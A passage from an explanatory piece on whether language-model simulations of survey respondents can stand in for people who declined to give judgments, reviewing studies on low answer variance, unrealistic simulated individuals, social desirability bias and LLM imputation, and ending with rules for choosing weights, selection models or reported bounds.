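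One of the texts was an angry comment telling religious men to stop making laws about women's bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. A Llama model given a woman's profile assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to "very offensive". Four women are too few to represent women in general, but the example shows how using a profile can remove the minority view within a group.

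Simulated people's answers also vary too little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked each simulated person the same survey question 50 times. For 57% of person-question pairs, the answer never changed. Asking a model to describe the spread of opinion in a group worked better than adding up its individual answers, which fits the success of Amin and colleagues' method.

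Even when the totals are right, the simulated individuals may be unrealistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of 100 answers from six models with those of real people in two US surveys. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated person, focusing on the people with the poorest matches, and divided this by the same distance between real people. A score of 1 means that the simulation is as close as another sample of people would be. On a survey of values, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the human totals scored 1.16, though it had access to the real totals and the models did not. A second program, which also reproduced the links between pairs of questions, scored 1.04. Even after the researchers corrected the models'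 totals, the models scored worse on average than this second program. Larger models and more reasoning reduced the gap but did not close it.

Errors may be worse on contested subjects. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested three models on questions about subjects such as refugees, gun control and gay marriage. On average, all three chose the socially approved answer more often than real Americans did. Asking what "this respondent" would think helped with two of the models, but urging the models to be sincere did not reliably help and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. A developer can't assume that the error goes in a particular direction on assisted dying, because it isn't obvious which view a model would treat as the approved one.

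Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested a case closer to the developer's problem. They deleted half the real answers to each of 140 survey questions, had six language models and several statistical programs fill the gaps, and checked whether an analysis of the completed data gave the right result. When the deletions depended on the missing answers themselves, the 95% intervals from the best language model contained the true value about 88% of the time. The standard statistical method did equally well and took seconds instead of about 15 minutes.

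The language model was less reliable across subjects. In its worst survey, its intervals contained the truth only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the standard method in its worst survey. For another model, the figure was 50%. The lowest results came from surveys about race and about gender and leadership. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that language models may be more useful for proposing scenarios than for producing the main estimate. A developer could use a model to generate several plausible approval rates among objectors, then show how each would change the result.

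A developer with thousands of contested items could also have a model predict decliners' judgments on every item and ask a random sample of decliners to judge a few hundred of them. If the model overstated approval by an average of 12 points on those items, the developer could subtract 12 points from its average prediction for the rest. This method requires fewer human answers, but it still requires some, and it works only if the decliners who reply represent the others.

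### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the developer knows about the people who declined. These rules give priority to real judgments from decliners.

1. If a random sample of decliners has judged some of the items, weight their answers to stand for all decliners. Report bounds as well, to allow for those who did not reply.
2. If there was no follow-up, use weights only when every relevant group has enough members in the pool, the weights include people's attitude to the practice, and outside evidence suggests that participants judge like the decliners in their group.
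3. Use a selection model only when something random, such as the number of reminders, clearly changed who took part and could not have changed their judgments. Show the results for more than one assumed shape.
4. If none of these conditions holds, report the bounds and do not choose a single figure.

Developers can use simulated judgments to come up with scenarios under any of these rules, but they should not base the main estimate on those judgments without first checking them against real people who declined.

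When reporting a range, the developer should state the share who declined and any assumption that narrowed the range. If two defensible methods disagree, the developer should report both results. If the range includes 50%, the developer should not publish a majority label. In the example, this rules out a label for the first answer before the follow-up, and for the second answer even after it. The developer could ask more decliners about the second answer, or leave it out of the training data and say why.
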